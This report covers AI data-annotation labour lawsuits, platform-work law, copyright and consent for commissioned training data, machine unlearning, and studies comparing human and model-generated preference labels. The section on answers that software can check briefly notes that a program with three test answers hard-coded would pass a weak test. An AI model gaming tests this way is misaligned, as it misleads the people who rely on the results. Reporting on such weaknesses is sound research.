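Steve McKinney, a former Scale worker, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), McKinney alleged that Scale promised $25 to $40 an hour, then reduced or refused pay when tasks ran over their time limits. Others later sued, including Outlier workers who said they had to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological support.

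Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the claims, which it disputed. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that the court has given preliminary approval, which lets the parties notify those people. They can object before the judge makes a final decision. If, for example, 10,000 people shared the money equally, each would receive $1,250 before lawyers' fees.

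King & Siegel, which represents employees, argues that Scale settled because it would struggle to pass the ABC test. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid paying for a trial. A settlement leaves the legal question open, so other vendors can keep calling their annotators contractors. Federal officials have not resolved it either. The Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*.

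In the same month, a worker represented by Clarkson Law Firm sued Surge AI, alleging that it deliberately misclassified its annotators. The complaint also seeks pay for training time and repayment of expenses. Clarkson reports no settlement or judgment. Misclassification suits over AI training were still pending in California in July 2026, according to *'Hidden Workforce'* (Kaufman Dolowich, 2026), in which a San Francisco lawyer predicts more.

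The suit against Mercor is larger but at an earlier stage. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports that a worker filed it in a Texas federal court on 8 May 2026, accusing Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration, according to *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026).

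In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. Many American arbitration agreements also require people to bring their claims individually. Someone owed $800 may not find it worthwhile to hire a lawyer, but 30,000 people with the same complaint would together have a claim worth $24 million. The judge's decision on arbitration could therefore matter as much to the contractors as whether they are employees.

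### Platform-work law in Europe and elsewhere

The European Union's Platform Work Directive resembles the California rule. If the facts show that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

The directive includes online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides. It applies to work done in the European Union, wherever the platform is based, if the platform uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It therefore covers an annotator in Spain who takes tasks from an American platform, but not one in Kenya who labels pictures for a German company.

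Self-employed platform workers also gain some rights. A platform that suspends an account must give written reasons, and the worker can ask for a person to review the decision. These rules address the kind of suspension that the Outlier worker described. But they depend on national law, so if a country misses the deadline, workers there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

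The International Labour Organization (ILO) has been preparing a binding standard for platform work. SOMO wrote in March 2026 that the standard could protect people who do AI data work through platforms. ILO member states had planned a final vote on a convention for their June conference. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and usually takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it. Even if member states adopted this one in June, it can't yet give any data worker an enforceable right.

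As of October 2025, Kenya had no specific law on data annotation (AFP, 2025). General employment law still protects employees of outsourcing companies such as Sama, which has done work for Meta and OpenAI. The dispute in the Kenyan courts is over whether the foreign customer is also responsible. Content moderators sued Meta and its contractors, and Meta denied being the moderators' employer. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan courts could hear claims against Meta, but it did not decide whether Meta owed the moderators anything. A judgment in the moderators' favour would help annotators only as a precedent.

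Kenyan workers also worry that Parliament will weaken their position. Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford that rates companies on how they treat workers, reports that 35 people linked to the Africa Tech Workers movement went to court over a 2024 draft business law. They regard the draft as legal approval of exploitation. SOMO argues that governments face pressure to loosen protections because companies can easily move data work to another country.

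### Workers' organisations

Kenya's Data Labelers Association campaigns for better pay, benefits and mental health care, and for an end to harsh secrecy agreements. Asia, the former labeller of pornography, is its secretary general. In October 2025 the association was preparing a code of conduct for the large labelling platforms, according to AFP. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, at the Nairobi Arboretum, to sign up members and help them tell their stories. It has had more success with publicity and recruitment than with pay. A code of conduct needs the platforms' cooperation, and the association has no single employer to negotiate with because its members work for many companies.

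In 2023, American raters training Google's AI through the vendor Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after they complained and organised with the Alphabet Workers Union. For someone paid for 29 hours a week, that is an extra $130.50 a week.

In 2024 Google ended a contract that had provided about 30 percent of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to work more efficiently and would move the work to new suppliers. No public evidence shows that the raters' raise was the reason, but they had negotiated with a vendor that Google could replace. Appen cut at least 100 employees, and SOMO could not establish how many raters lost their work.

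## Ownership and consent

Whether someone is an employee or a contractor also affects who owns what they make. Copyright, the right to control copying of a work, normally belongs at first to the person who created it. A developer that pays a freelancer for a photograph gets the file and permission to use it as both sides intended. The developer usually needs a signed contract to own the copyright as well.

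### Work made for hire in the United States

US law makes an exception for employees. When someone creates a work as part of their job, it is a work made for hire, and the employer owns the copyright from the start. A photograph can qualify even if photography isn't the person's main duty. Fstoppers' *The Photographer Fired Over a Newsweek Cover* (2026) describes the case of LaRue, a company safety coordinator whose picture of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing appeared on the cover of Newsweek. A court ruled that the picture belonged to his employer.

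Detailed instructions don't turn a freelancer into an employee. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a charity claimed the copyright in a sculpture because it had paid for the work and told the sculptor what it wanted. The Supreme Court disagreed because the sculptor had used his own tools and studio, taken on a single job and received no employee benefits. A photographer who follows a developer's brief at home with their own camera is in much the same position. The copyright test differs from California's ABC test, so an annotator could count as an employee for wages and as a contractor for copyright.

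A freelancer's work can still be made for hire if both sides sign a document that calls it that and the work falls into one of nine categories:

- a contribution to a collective work, such as a magazine
- part of a film or other audiovisual work
- a translation
- a supplementary work, such as a foreword or an index
- a compilation
- an instructional text
- a test
- answer material for a test
- an atlas

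Congress wrote this list in 1976 with publishers and film studios in mind, and it doesn't include photographs as a separate category. A developer could argue that a dataset is a compilation or a collective work and that each picture is a contribution to it, but this argument is untested. Video is more likely to fit the list. A benchmark's questions might count as a test and its rubrics as answer material, although Congress was presumably thinking of tests for people.

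If a work fits none of the work-for-hire categories, the developer needs an assignment, which is a signed transfer of the copyright. Contracts often include both a work-for-hire clause and an assignment, so that the assignment takes effect if the clause fails. A click can count as a signature. In 2013 a federal appeals court accepted an assignment that estate agents had made by agreeing to a website's terms before uploading photographs of houses. Many contributors deliver pictures to data vendors in the same way.

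Without a signed transfer, the buyer has only a licence (permission to use the work), which courts can infer from what the parties did. In *Effects Associates v. Cohen* (1990), a film-maker used special-effects footage he had ordered without getting a written transfer. The effects company kept the copyright, but the court found that it had permitted him to use the footage in his film by making and delivering it for that purpose. A photographer who delivers pictures to a brief headed "AI training" has probably given similar permission. Such a licence isn't exclusive, so the photographer can sell the same pictures to another developer.

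An author can cancel a copyright assignment after 35 years, even if the contract forbids this, but works made for hire carry no such right. Training photographs will probably have little value by then, so developers lose little by relying on assignment. In California they have a reason to prefer it, because a company that commissions a work under a work-for-hire agreement and gets all the copyright counts as the creator's employer for workers' compensation insurance.

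Many labels have no copyright to transfer, because US law protects only works that show a little creativity, however much effort went into them. The word "walrus" under a photograph doesn't qualify, but a 200-word caption or a carefully written rubric probably does. Vendors rely on secrecy agreements to control labels that copyright doesn't cover.

### The United Kingdom and Germany

British law also gives employers the copyright in what employees make at work, but it has no list of commissioned works that a contract can treat the same way. A freelancer owns the copyright in a commissioned photograph until they sign an assignment. Until 1989, the customer who paid for the photograph owned the copyright, so the present rule was a deliberate change.

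*Ray v. Classic FM* (1998) concerned work very similar to annotation. Robin Ray, a music expert, had sorted and rated classical recordings as a consultant to a British radio station, which then wanted to license the resulting database to stations abroad. The court held that Ray owned the copyright in his work and that the station could use it only for broadcasting in the United Kingdom. A developer that orders captions for one model and later wants to sell the dataset could run into the same problem.

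British photographers also have moral rights. They can ask for a credit once they have formally asserted the right to one, and they can object to a distorted version of their work that would harm their reputation. They can't sell these rights but can waive them in writing. American law gives photographers moral rights only in photographs made for exhibition, in signed and numbered editions of up to 200. Nobody sees an altered picture during training, so moral rights matter mainly if the developer publishes the dataset or the model reproduces something close to the original.

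In Germany, authors can't sell their copyright, although their heirs can inherit it. The buyer gets rights to use the work, which can be exclusive. If the contract doesn't list the permitted uses, the law limits them to what the contract's purpose requires. A photographer who granted exclusive rights for a flat fee can license the work to others after ten years. The parties can rule this out in the contract if they don't intend to publish the work, and developers rarely publish training photographs.

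### An order for 500 kitchen photographs

Suppose a model developer orders 500 photographs of kitchens from a freelancer in each country and pays $5 for each, or $2,500 in total.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner if the contract doesn't mention copyright | Photographer | Photographer | Photographer |
| What the developer can then do | Use the pictures as both sides intended | Use them only as the order requires | Use them only as the contract's purpose requires |
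| What the developer needs for full control | A signed assignment, since a work-for-hire clause alone may fail | A signed assignment and a waiver of moral rights | An exclusive right that lists every intended use |
| Whether the photographer can resell | Yes, unless they assign the copyright or agree to exclusivity | Yes, unless they assign the copyright or agree to exclusivity | Yes, unless they grant exclusive rights, which may last only ten years |

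A developer that doesn't mind others using the same pictures needs only a non-exclusive licence. The contract should identify the photographs and permit their use in training and testing, their use in later models, and their transfer to other companies. It should also include the photographer's promise that the pictures are original and that everyone in them has signed a release. If two other developers would each pay $1 a picture for the same set of 500, an exclusive licence loses the photographer $1,000, so the photographer should ask for at least $1,000 more for it.

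When a developer gets photographs through a vendor, the vendor needs one contract with the photographer and another with the developer. A vendor that has only a licence from the photographer can't sell the developer ownership, even if it promises to.

### The Wall Street Journal contract

Photographs taken for a newspaper can become training data much later if the paper's contract allows it. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal announced new terms for freelance photographers, to take effect in 2026. The previous contract, from 2011, let photographers keep the copyright. According to *the wsj contract*, an account by Your Visual Colleagues, a group of freelancers campaigning against the change, the old terms let the paper pass pictures to others only for republication with the original article.

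Under the new terms, photographs taken on assignment are works made for hire. The Journal can use such a clause more easily than a model developer can, because a photograph for a newspaper is a contribution to a collective work, the first category on the list. The contract also lets the paper's owner license the photographs to anyone for any purpose, with no exception for AI training, and without telling the photographer or sharing the money.

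The Wall Street Journal told the Columbia Journalism Review that the changes were "essential for protecting the integrity of the Wall Street Journal's online archive" (*Exposure to Risk*, 2026). The newspaper immediately assigns joint copyright back to the photographer, who can license the pictures to others after ten days. It also promises to send photographers any customers who want to license a single picture.

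Photographers object that they would lose control of their work without gaining the security of a job. By July, 650 of them had joined the campaign, including Daniella Zalcman, who wrote the CJR article. Brian Frank, who has worked for the paper since 2008, told CJR that he has regularly licensed pictures from his assignments for $3,000 to $5,000. *The Stock Photo Industry and Generative AI* (Wolff, 2025) describes how photographers used to earn similar income by selling outtakes, the pictures a magazine didn't print, through stock libraries. Zalcman founded Women Photograph, whose *Statement on The Wall Street Journal Contract* objects that its members must choose between losing assignments and losing their copyright.

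Joint copyright protects only part of this income. Under American law, either co-owner can grant a non-exclusive licence without the other's consent. A photographer could therefore license a picture to a developer but couldn't promise exclusivity, and the developer might already have the picture from the Journal. Co-owners must normally share licensing profits, but the contract exempts the Journal from this duty.

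The fear of AI training comes from a May 2024 deal, worth as much as $250 million, that lets OpenAI train on the news archives of News Corp, the Journal's owner. Frank asked the Journal's management whether his outtakes could become training data, and they said they didn't know. He photographs immigrants and other vulnerable people, and a photo editor typically checks the outtakes for details that could identify them, such as street addresses and name tags. The Journal did not answer CJR's questions about whether it would share photographs with OpenAI or take measures to protect such people. The new contract permits the sharing, but there is no public evidence that it has happened.

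The New York Times's contract with photographers weakens the Journal's case that it needs to be the legal author to protect its archive. According to *the wsj contract*, Times photographers assign the newspaper a joint copyright but remain the authors. They keep the right to cancel the assignment after 35 years and receive half the revenue when the Times licenses their pictures to others.

Campaigners have won better terms but not ownership. In December 2025, Photo Editor's *new wsj contract* reported that the Wall Street Journal had offered to raise its day rate from $500 to $600, and the Journal later went up to $650. At an extra $150 a day, it would take 20 days of work to make up for one lost $3,000 licence.

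### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

A developer can own everything its contractors wrote and still infringe someone else's copyright if the contractors copied that person's work. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, discovered this after ordering training data for a legal search engine.

Ross's program let lawyers ask questions in plain language and get passages from about ten million court opinions. The opinions have no copyright, but Ross needed examples of which passages answered which questions. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, had similar examples. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of single points of law, and link each to the passage it summarises. Ross asked for a licence, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to the trial judge's ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Bibas,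 2025).

Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from LegalEase Solutions, which hired lawyers to write them. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the lawyers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. LegalEase gave the lawyers a guide to making questions from Westlaw headnotes. The guide told them not to copy and paste, but many changed very little of the wording. The real examples are under seal, so Bibas made one up, in which a headnote beginning "Originality, for copyright purposes, means" becomes a question beginning "Does originality for copyright purposes mean" and continues in almost the same words.

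The lawyers also used Westlaw's judgement about which passages were relevant. The ruling on appeal, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), notes that the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Much of the annotation Ross had paid for as new was therefore Westlaw's.

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Judge Bibas left most of the dispute for a jury in 2023, but changed his mind while preparing for the trial. He compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with the memo questions and the court opinions, and in February 2025 he ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243 of them. He counted only headnotes where the copying was so obvious that no reasonable jury could deny it. If each of those headnotes produced one memo, they account for about 9 percent of the memos ordered.

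Ross argued that headnotes merely restate the law, which nobody owns. Bibas compared the editor to a sculptor, who creates something original by choosing which parts of a block of marble to remove. He also rejected Ross's defence of fair use, a rule that permits some copying without permission. American judges consider four factors:

| Factor | Winner | Bibas's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the copying | Thomson Reuters | Ross used the headnotes commercially, to build a similar research tool |
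| Nature of the original | Ross | Headnotes are much less creative than a novel |
| Amount copied | Ross | Ross's users never saw a headnote |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and its copying could also harm a market for legal training data |

Bibas gave the most weight to the effect on the market. He also pointed out that Ross could have had LegalEase write everything it needed without infringing, so the problem was how LegalEase's lawyers wrote the data, not that Ross commissioned it.

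Three appeal judges upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Ross had stressed that it used the headnotes only to train the program, but TechSpot (2026) quotes the court as calling this use "minimally transformative at best", because the program served the same purpose as Westlaw. On appeal, Ross didn't dispute that the lawyers had copied or that it was responsible for their actions, so the court didn't have to decide when a buyer is responsible for a vendor's copying.

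Dave Hansen objects in the title of Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court "Gets Merger Wrong". Merger is the rule that copyright doesn't protect a sentence if there are very few ways to express its idea. Merger has some force here because a lawyer who rephrases a legal rule too freely may change its meaning. Bibas had replied that there are many ways to state a point of law.

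Ross wants all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports that Ross asked to have until 3 November to file its petition. In the petition, Ross argues that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The petition appears to be still pending. If the ruling stands, a jury may still have to decide which of the 2,243 copyrights had expired and whether Ross infringed thousands of other headnotes.

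Ross's program found existing text instead of writing its own. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this difference from generative AI, but that lawyers expect its reasoning to come up almost immediately in other AI cases.

Buyers of commissioned text need to know what material the writers consult as they work. A guide that tells writers to start from a competitor's product is a clear warning. A buyer with access to the likely sources can compare a sample of the text with them, as Bibas did. The buyer can also make the vendor promise to cover any damages, although a small vendor may not have the money.

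### Documents from past employers

Contractors can also bring in text they wrote but don't own. In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI and the vendor Handshake had asked contractors to upload real work from current or past jobs, such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations, for testing AI agents. The instructions told contractors to remove confidential and personal information first. An intellectual property lawyer told Wired that this relied heavily on the contractors' judgement. OpenAI declined to comment.

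Mercor tells its contractors not to upload employers' documents, but its chief executive has conceded that it can happen. None of this proves that any particular company's secrets reached a model.

Removing names from a document doesn't change who owns it. If a financial analyst wrote a report as a bank's employee, the bank owns the copyright, and the analyst can't license the report to a developer. The report may also contain trade secrets, such as the bank's method of valuing a company. Under American law, a developer can be liable for acquiring a trade secret if it had reason to know that the contractor was breaking a duty of secrecy. A developer that explicitly asked for work from past jobs would find it harder to claim that it didn't know.

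Contractors can use the skills they learned in a job. An analyst, for example, can invent a company, make up its accounts and write a new report on it. Developers want the real files because new work costs more than uploading an old file, and because invented accounts may lack the errors and gaps that make real work difficult.

### The people in the pictures

Buying the copyright from a photographer doesn't settle the rights of the people in the photographs. In many American states, a company needs permission to use someone's face or name commercially, and a model release provides it. Wolff distinguishes commercial stock photographs, which come with broad releases, from news pictures. Newspapers can generally publish pictures of public events without releases, so a developer that licenses a news archive may get copyright permission for pictures of millions of people without any agreement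 from those people.

People who signed older releases may not have expected their pictures to be used for AI training. A new release should therefore say that a model will learn from the picture, whether the model can generate or recognise faces, who else will receive the files, and what happens if the person changes their mind.

Illinois has the best-known American law on biometric data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It covers voiceprints and scans of face or hand geometry. Photographs are excluded, but courts have applied the law to face measurements that software takes from them. Before collecting biometric data, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. The law bans selling biometric data even with consent, which seriously restricts data vendors.

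People can sue for $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without showing financial loss. Since 2024 a person can recover only once for repeated collection of the same data by the same method. A vendor that carelessly scanned the faces of 2,000 people in Illinois without releases would still risk $2 million.

In 2019 IBM published a collection for which it had measured faces in about a million photographs from the website Flickr. The photographs' owners had shared them under licences that allowed reuse, but those licences didn't include consent from the people pictured. Two people from Illinois sued IBM, and also Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded the collection. In 2022 a court ruled for Microsoft and Amazon because they had acted mostly outside Illinois.

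It is less clear how the law applies to head-mounted video. Software that tracks 21 points on a hand might count as scanning hand geometry. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that a face scan falls under the law only if it can identify someone, and finger positions recorded to teach a robot to fold shirts may not meet that test.

### Withdrawing consent in Europe

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a picture or recording of an identifiable person is personal data, and a company needs a legal basis for using it. One basis is consent, which must be as easy to withdraw as to give. If the person withdraws consent, the company must stop using the data and delete it, unless it has another legal basis. Its earlier use of the data remains lawful.

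The right to withdraw consent belongs to the person in the picture, even after the copyright is sold. The photographer can't waive this right for a woman photographed in one of the 500 kitchens, and a clause calling her release irrevocable doesn't remove it. The developer may want to rely on its contract with her or on its legitimate interests instead of consent. If it relies on legitimate interests, she can object, and the developer must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Using her face to identify her usually requires explicit consent.

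Deleting a contributor's photographs is simple if the developer and vendor have kept track of every copy. Sony AI could honour withdrawals from its test set by deleting the photographs. But deleting them doesn't change a model that has already trained on them.

A model with one parameter shows why. Suppose the parameter starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards that example's value. The examples have values of 10, 4 and 8, and the first is the woman's photograph.

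| | Start | After her photograph (10) | After the next example (4) | After the last example (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With her photograph | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| Without it | 0 | – | 2 | 5 |

Her photograph moved the parameter by 5, but subtracting 5 from the final value gives 1.25, when the right answer is 5. Her photograph also affected the later steps, because they started from a value it had already changed. The correction is easy to work out with one parameter and a simple rule, but a large model has billions of parameters, and each step depends on all the earlier ones in a much more complicated way.

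The only sure way to remove a person's photographs from a trained model is to train it again without them, which can cost millions of dollars. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. This is cheaper because a withdrawal requires retraining only one of the models, but each model learns from less data, which can make the combined answers less accurate. Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the photographs. They are faster, but it is hard to prove that the photographs no longer influence the model.

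One photograph among a billion usually has a tiny effect on an image generator. The risk of memorisation is greater when a model is trained on many similar pictures, because image generators are more likely to memorise images that occur repeatedly. The likeness of someone who posed for a commissioned set of 50 nearly identical pictures may therefore be easier to recover from a model than that of a stranger in a single scraped snapshot.

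In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data may itself contain personal data, depending on how likely it is that someone could extract it. If a developer used the data unlawfully, an authority can order it to delete the dataset or even the model, though European regulators haven't decided that deletion is always required. The case for such an order is weaker when someone withdraws consent after the model was lawfully trained.

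In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of misleading users about face recognition and about deleting their pictures. To settle the case, Everalbum had to delete the photographs of users who had deactivated their accounts, and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photographs.

Developers can avoid some of these disputes by telling people before they sign that withdrawal will keep their pictures out of later training but can't undo training already done. They can also wait a few weeks after collecting the pictures before using them, so that people who quickly change their minds can withdraw in time.

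## Human labels compared with model-generated labels

A label written by a model needs no release, wage or copyright transfer, and it costs very little. Developers therefore have good reason to find out which annotators' work a model can do. In preference comparisons, models can replace people at every step. Banerjee and colleagues made synthetic comparisons for their November 2026 study as follows:

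1. A language model with 8 billion parameters takes on a randomly chosen persona and writes a request to a chatbot.
2. The same model answers the request twice, with different random choices, so the two answers differ.
3. Software removes repetitive conversations and those of unusual length.
4. A second, larger model picks the better answer. It votes 32 times, with the answers in random order, and the majority decides.

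The order is random because a model's preference can change with superficial features such as the order or length of the answers, as *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes. The voting accounts for nearly all the cost. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of about 105,000 comparisons of chatbot answers at $1,068, of which $1,053 was for judging.

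Anthropic made model-generated labels well known in 2022 with a method called Constitutional AI. People wrote a short list of principles, and a model criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit them. The model then chose which of two answers followed the principles better. These choices replaced human comparisons about harmfulness, but people still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness. In 2023, Google researchers tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the preferences. People liked summaries from the resulting model about as much as summaries from a model trained on human feedback. Model judges spread because human comparisons were expensive, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

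### Answers that software can check

Many problems in mathematics and programming need no judge at all. If the answer to a problem is 42, a program compares the model's final answer with 42:

reward = 1 if the answer matches, and 0 if it doesn't

For code, software runs the model's program on a set of tests and gives a reward if the program passes. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this amounts to a rubric with one criterion. The model can attempt each problem thousands of times without anyone reading its answers.

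People may still have to write the problems and the tests, and their mistakes affect training. If a test rejects correct programs, the model learns to avoid writing such programs. If a test checks only three inputs, a program with those three answers written into it will pass.

Most other work has no such check, so developers have to choose between human and model judgement. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that answers to medical questions can be partly correct, incomplete or dangerously wrong, and involving doctors in every case is costly.

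### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and model-generated labels at equal cost. They used DPO to train three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts. They assumed that a human comparison cost $1.30, while a synthetic one cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarisation.

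| Budget | Human comparisons | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | About 9,800 | About 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | About 98,000 | About 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Each trained model's quality was measured by its win rate, the share of 2,048 test prompts on which another model, gpt-oss-20b, preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

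Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget from $100 to $1,000. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, after which win rates levelled off or fell. Olmo's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent at the $1,000 budget. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that additional examples from a single small generator contain less and less new information, and that training on too many of them can make the model worse.

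Human data improved the models slowly, but they kept improving as the budget grew. On helpfulness, the best human dataset, HelpSteer3, barely changed the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen passed their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not. On summarisation, none of the three models passed its best synthetic-data result using human data. Llama reached 59 percent with human data and 72 percent with synthetic data.

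Training on small amounts of human data made Qwen worse at summarising. Its win rate fell from 41 percent without training to 20 percent after 230 human comparisons, and took about 6,000 comparisons to recover. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and Banerjee and colleagues suspect that a small training set damaged this ability before there was enough data to improve it.

They also tried spending 95 to 99 percent of $13,000 on human data and the rest on synthetic data. The mixtures almost always did worse than the better of the two sources alone. But synthetic data is so cheap that even with 99 percent of the budget spent on human data, the mixture contained about 1.3 synthetic helpfulness comparisons for each human one.

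An older experiment, reported in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024), found more value in mixing human and synthetic data. Ashok and May replaced human examples with ones written by GPT-3.5 in eight datasets for checking facts and answering questions about a text. Replacing 90 percent of the examples usually hurt performance only a little, but replacing the last 10 percent hurt it a lot. On one dataset, it took more than 17,000 extra synthetic examples to match 200 human ones, or at least 85 per human example. Even at that rate, synthetic data would be cheaper at Banerjee and colleagues' prices for helpfulness, since one human comparison costs as much as 127 synthetic ones.

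### What the experiment leaves open

The price of $1.30 comes from a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 items. It covers only the workers' pay, not a vendor's margin or extra checking. Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern at prices from $1.00 to $1.60. Expert work costs far more. At Mercor's January 2026 average of $86 an hour, $1.30 buys 54 seconds. A higher price would make human data look worse in this experiment, but experts may also supply knowledge that a small generator lacks, which the experiment didn't test.

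The test also suited the synthetic data in some ways. The helpfulness prompts came from an Anthropic collection, and the synthetic conversations imitated that collection's format and length, averaging 180 tokens, while HelpSteer3's averaged 1,052. For summaries, the judge's instructions were to reject answers that were too long or contained stray commentary, even if they covered more of the post. Models trained on human data wrote summaries averaging 213 tokens, compared with 92 for those trained on synthetic data. Some of what models learned from the synthetic data may therefore have been when to stop writing, which doesn't require human insight.

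Two of the researchers checked the judge by labelling 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80 percent of the time and with the judge 72 and 76 percent of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60 percent of the time and with the judge 78 and 66 percent of the time. These results are reassuring, but with only 50 comparisons per task, the margin of error is more than 10 percentage points.

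A second model judge gave broadly similar verdicts, but models can miss the same problems. In tests of health chatbots, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) found that two model judges agreed with each other but not with people, who penalised missing information and subtle errors more heavily.

Human data also varied widely in quality. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit scores, and all three ended up worse than without training. The Reddit users had not been asked which answer was more helpful, and a joke can score higher than good advice. By contrast, annotators for HelpSteer3 compared chatbot answers under explicit guidelines.

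### Faults that model judges miss

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) studied a weakness that could affect any experiment with a model judge. They had a model insert errors into good answers to 500 hard questions. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command to delete inactive users, so the command would have deleted every user. Other models then tried to improve the answers, with or without a comment on the error.

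Comments helped both models tested fix planted errors. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6 percent with a comment and 86.3 percent without one, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9 percent with a comment and 42.7 percent without. When only the version written with a comment had fixed the error, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, should always have preferred that version. It did so in 80.9 percent of Qwen3-8B's cases but only 54.6 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's. The errors that a strong model can't fix without a comment seem to be the ones that a model judge is likely to overlook.

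A model wrote the comments on the planted errors, so that part of the experiment shows the value of outside information rather than of people. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 70 to 89 percent with complaints from 1,000 real conversations. But the users in those conversations were unpaid, and the automatic check of whether an answer had addressed the complaint agreed poorly with a human check. The result still weakens the case for synthetic data, because a judge that misses corrections would also miss some of what a model could learn from human data.

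Human checking can also improve training data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million existing preference comparisons to train reward models. In a smaller experiment, they started with a good set of comparisons and added others that either people or models had checked. Checking by people raised the reward model's average test score by 2.3 points, while checking by models raised it by 0.1, which could be chance.

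A further test showed that the gain depended on the information and tools annotators had. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Those who also had notes on what a good answer to each request needed raised it by 1.1 points. When they could also use search engines and chatbots to check facts and run code, they raised it by 3.2 points. The best "human" labels therefore came from people working with models. Both tests covered only one round of an eight-round process, and newer models might be better at checking answers.

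Before a model judged a new comparison, Liu and colleagues also showed it similar ones that people had already labelled. This improved the reward model by 0.9 points over checking by models alone, and it let them filter millions of comparisons without paying for millions of human judgements.

### Who should write the criteria

In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the gap between people and models is much larger. The test has 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference, and experts wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked the preferred answer 51.5 percent of the time with no rubric, 54.6 percent with a rubric it wrote itself, and 82.9 percent with the experts' rubric. All seven models tested scored 22 to 28 points higher with the experts' rubrics than with their own.

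One user asked for a program to translate every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric required the answer to state that this was unrealistic and specify which queries the program could handle. The model's rubric required particular software libraries, so an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything scored higher. Producing more rubrics didn't help, because the models kept adding minor requirements and missing the important ones.

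Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of answers that would mislead a judge, for example because the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests. RubricBench measures how well models judge answers, not what a model learns from the judgements.

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 draft rubrics for 7,034 medical questions, and doctors corrected them. A small Qwen model scored 40.6 on HealthBench before training, 46.9 after training on the drafts and 51.0 after training on the corrected rubrics. On a separate test of medical safety and ethics, however, training on the drafts led to a higher score than training on the corrected rubrics (85.3 against 81.7).

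The drafts already contained some expert judgement, because three doctors had chosen the better of two answers to each question before GPT-5.1 wrote the rubric. Lyu and colleagues then worked with doctors to condense the corrected rubrics into 119 general principles. Rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote from these principles scored 51.1, as good as the rubrics the doctors had corrected. Using the principles on another 16,872 questions raised the score to 52.9 without a doctor writing a rubric for each one.

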